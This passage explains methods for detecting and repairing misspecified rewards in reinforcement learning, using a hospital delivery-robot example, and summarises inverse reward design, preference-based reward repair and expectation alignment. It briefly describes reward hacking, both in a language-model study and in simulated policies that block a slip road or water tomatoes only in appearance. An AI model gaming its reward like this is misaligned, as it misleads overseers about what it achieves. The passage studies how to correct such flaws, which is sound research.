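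That test wouldn't reveal the ban, because the inferred weights reproduce the old trips perfectly. Running the old robot's software in the new building would reveal it. With no frail patients there, the inferred weights predict the dry route on 81% of trips, whereas weights of 1 and 0.2 predict it on fewer than 1%, so a few trips would be enough to distinguish between them.

The hospital can check whether the tasks differ by measuring the risk that the weight represents. In the skid example, a 0.1% chance of a skid per wet metre justified a weight of 0.9. If tests on the new floor show a 0.02% chance, the right weight there is 0.18. The old robot's priorities and the engineers' reward would then both be about right for their own buildings, and neither should change.

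Evidence of a mistake in the current reward has to come from people who know what the robot is for, but they don't have to supply weights. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how closely a reward's ranking of possible behaviours agrees with a person's. The paper notes that this can separate two rewards that have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. The hospital could ask ward staff to rank routes in both buildings and check which reward's ranking is closer to theirs in each.

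| Better match in the old building | Better match in the new building | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred reward | Inferred reward | The current reward is mistaken |
| Inferred reward | Current reward | The tasks call for different rewards |
| Current reward | Current reward | The inference went wrong |

Staff can also be wrong. If they overestimate the risk of skids, as the nurses might have, their rankings will favour a high penalty in both buildings, so the skid tests are a useful check.

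### Inverse reward design

Few methods for revising a reward start from a past policy, but *IR$^3$* (2026) does. It uses a form of IRL to recover the reward behind a language model's fine-tuning from the change in the model's behaviour, then checks that reward for signs of reward hacking and tries to correct any it finds. To test the recovery step, the researchers tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on five known reward models, so they could compare the recovered reward with the real one.

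The other methods use different evidence, although an inferred reward can contribute to each. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the reward the designer wrote. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests her reward on maps with only dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava, which she never thought of, and drives into it.

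Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that Alice's reward is evidence about what she wants, but only in the kind of place where she tested it. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour there. If $w^*$ is the vector of true weights and $\tilde w$ the one she wrote, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the feature totals that a robot using $\tilde w$ would collect in the training task, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights. No weight on lava affects behaviour on a map without lava, so the distribution leaves that weight wide open.

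The exact calculation compares Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written, and requires solving the training task for each one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also tried a shortcut in which they planned with her reward in the training task, treated the result as β demonstrations and ran maximum-entropy IRL on them. This version applies IRL to the behaviour that the current reward would produce, not to the behaviour of an earlier decision-maker.

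This gives the hospital a way to combine the two sources. Suppose the engineers tested their reward in a building where the only detour takes four extra minutes and avoids two wet metres. With a weight of 0.2, the robot drives through the water, as it would with any weight below 2. The tests therefore support 0.93 about as well as 0.2, and only the old robot's logs provide real evidence about where in that range the weight should be. If the hospital believes that both robots should have the same priorities, it can multiply the two likelihoods, and the estimated weight will be close to 0.93.

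Suppose instead that the engineers had also watched the robot drive through two wet metres to save one minute, and had approved. Their approval implies a weight below 0.5, which conflicts with the logs. No single weight fits both, so either the tasks differ or someone has misread the old robot. The engineers' test records are worth keeping because a weight that affected the robot's behaviour in testing deserves much more trust than one that didn't.

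### Planning with uncertain weights

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot looks for the path with the best worst case, because maximising the average reward would ignore the uncertainty about lava. It draws a set of possible weights from the distribution and judges each path by the weights that make it look worst. If the weight can be anything from 0 to 2, the hospital's short route could be equivalent to anything from 5 to 25 minutes, whereas the dry route is always 12, so the cautious choice is the dry route.

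The worst case depends on each feature's zero point, since the planner compares totals from different rewards. In a preliminary test, measuring the features relative to their expected totals in the training task worked best. Finding the worst weights separately for each step also worked better than finding one set for the whole path.

In the experiments, simulated designers wrote rewards for grid maps made of 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava. A robot that took the designed reward literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design with cautious planning. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per square. Both robots did worse when the designer put the reward on the output of a terrain classifier, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

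In another test, which involved correlated features, two sets of sensors gave matching readings for every square during training, but on the test maps one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The training maps provided no evidence about which set to rely on. The cautious robot went to squares that both sets registered as targets.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids anything unfamiliar, even when it would be beneficial, such as an unexpected pot of gold. The hospital robot might refuse to use a new covered walkway because nobody had tested it. The researchers also modelled the designer's errors as random, with no consistent bias, and ran no tests with human designers.

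### Asking the designer

Asking the designer questions can reduce the need for caution. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), Mindermann, Shah and colleagues describe a designer, also called Alice, who is building an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In her test data, penalties on price and layovers are enough for the assistant to choose the right flight, so she forgets the penalty on overnight flights. Inverse reward design would show that this penalty is uncertain, but could not determine what it should be.

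The active version asks Alice to choose between a few candidate rewards. It might offer her two that both ignore layovers, where one selects a $6 overnight flight and the other selects an $8 daytime flight. Neither selects the flight she wants, but if she chooses the second, that shows she minds overnight flights. The program chooses the question whose answer is likely to be most informative, updates the distribution after she answers, and asks another.

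Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated answers on a flight task with 20 features and on a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. After about five answers, even randomly chosen questions with small sets of candidates gave better results in new environments than repeating the original method with its full list of 10,000 candidate rewards. Choosing questions by how much information their answers would provide improved the results further. When the true reward included interactions between features but the program assumed it had none, the program became confident and still performed badly in new environments. A hidden ban would cause the same false confidence.

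An inferred reward can supply the candidates. The hospital could show its engineers a robot with a weight of 0.2 and one with 0.93, in a corridor where the two act differently, and ask which they want. The old behaviour is then used only to choose the question, so a faulty inference wastes a little of the engineers' time but doesn't change the robot. However, the questions can reveal something about a feature only if it is present in the training environment. The corrections in Amin and colleagues' repeated IRL could cover missing features later, but the robot would make some mistakes in use.

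### Repairing a reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). The repaired reward for a move is

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{current}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

where *g* is a neural network that starts at zero. The method repeats four steps:

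1. Train a policy on the repaired reward.
2. Record trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, which can be one that people used before.
3. Ask a person which trajectory in each pair is better.
4. Refit *g* to all the answers so far.

There are many ways to make a reward agree with an answer. The fitting step therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agree}}\left[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \lambda_2 \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{disagree}}\left[g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2\right]$$

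The first term measures how badly the repaired reward predicts the answers. The second discourages changes to the rewards of pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. For pairs it ranked wrongly, the third discourages changes to the better trajectory's reward, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose this because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. The last two terms weaken as answers accumulate, in case the assumption is wrong.

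They tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose rewards are known to cause trouble.

| Task | Flaw in the current reward | What the trained policy does |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health |
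| Controlling automated cars on a motorway | Counts only average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Goes to the sprinkler and never waters them all |

The comparison methods included learning a reward from preferences alone, staying close to the reference policy, and residual reward modelling. Residual reward modelling, published in 2025 by a different Cao and colleagues, also learns an additive correction, but without PBRR's extra terms or its comparisons with a reference policy. After two rounds of corrections, PBRR was well ahead of every other method on three of the tasks and level with the best on traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat them all, and its policies outperformed the reference policy on every task. It still did well when the reference policy was random.

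These results come from three runs per task, in which a program gave the answers according to the true reward. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair eventually made the policy worse.

A theorem guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that people answer without error and judge each trajectory by how far its actions fell short of the best available ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a strong assumption for their experiments, where the simulated person compared whole trajectories by their total reward.

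PBRR often uses a past policy but doesn't apply IRL to it. In three of the four tasks, the reference policy was a copy of earlier behaviour, such as real pandemic measures. The method doesn't assume that this behaviour was right. People compare it with the new policy and can reject it, which makes PBRR less vulnerable than IRL to a hidden ban. For example, ward staff who compared the two routes in a building with no frail patients could say that the short one was better.

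If staff chose the dry route, the correction would have to lower the short route's reward by more than five minutes' worth. The correction could start from an inferred difference, an extra penalty of 0.73 for each wet metre. Without that starting point, the network has to learn what was wrong with the short route, and it might penalise that particular corridor instead of wet floor. Either correction would fit the answers, but only the penalty on wet floor would be useful in the next building.

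### Checking what the designer expected

Changing the reward's weights is the wrong remedy if the designer had the right priorities but mistaken beliefs about the environment. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) assumes that people write a reward to get some behaviour they have in mind, and that they use their own beliefs about the environment to predict what behaviour the reward will produce. It defines a reward as misspecified if it would meet the person's expectations in the environment as they imagine it, but can lead to a policy that violates them in the real one.

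They illustrate this with a supervisor who wants an agent to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but is confused about what each switch does. Any reward the supervisor approves of makes the agent press the wrong switch, so they conclude that there may be no single true reward for a method like inverse reward design to find. The example works only if the reward is for pressing a switch. If the reward were for being in the safe state, the agent would press the right switch whatever the supervisor believed, because it plans with the real dynamics. The conclusion is therefore weaker for rewards that describe outcomes.

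Their algorithm infers expectations of two kinds, places the robot should reach and places it should avoid:

1. Plan with the designer's reward on the designer's own map.
2. List the places that every optimal policy visits, which may be goals, and those that no optimal policy visits, which may be forbidden.
3. Look for a policy in the real environment that reaches all the first and avoids all the second.
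4. If there isn't one, ask the designer about the places that cause the conflict, and try again.

For example, the engineers' map might show the short route passing behind a dialysis waiting room when the route actually goes through the room. Their reward has no penalty for entering the room, since they saw no need for one. The algorithm would detect that no optimal route on their map enters the room, search for a real route that also avoids it, and issue a query about the room if it found none.

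Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid with between 9 and 144 squares. It needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the grid, and less than four minutes. It never violated an expectation, which its design guarantees if the answers are correct. A version of inverse reward design violated about one to six expectations on average. But this version gave a high reward to every possible goal and a low one to every possibly forbidden place, with no distribution over rewards and no cautious planning, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. The algorithm also received the designer's exact beliefs, which the hospital would have to find out.

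Expectation alignment starts from the designer's reward and beliefs and doesn't use IRL, but an inferred reward could still help to locate the error. Suppose the short route in task A has eight wet metres but the engineers' map shows only one, and they say they expect the robot to take the dry route whenever the wet stretch is long. The gap between their weight of 0.2 and the inferred 0.93 then reflects a mistake in their reward, because a weight of 0.2 sends the robot through all eight metres. But if they expect the robot to cross eight wet metres to save four minutes, their weight already does what they want, and the hospital should look in the old robot's logs for an explanation of the gap.
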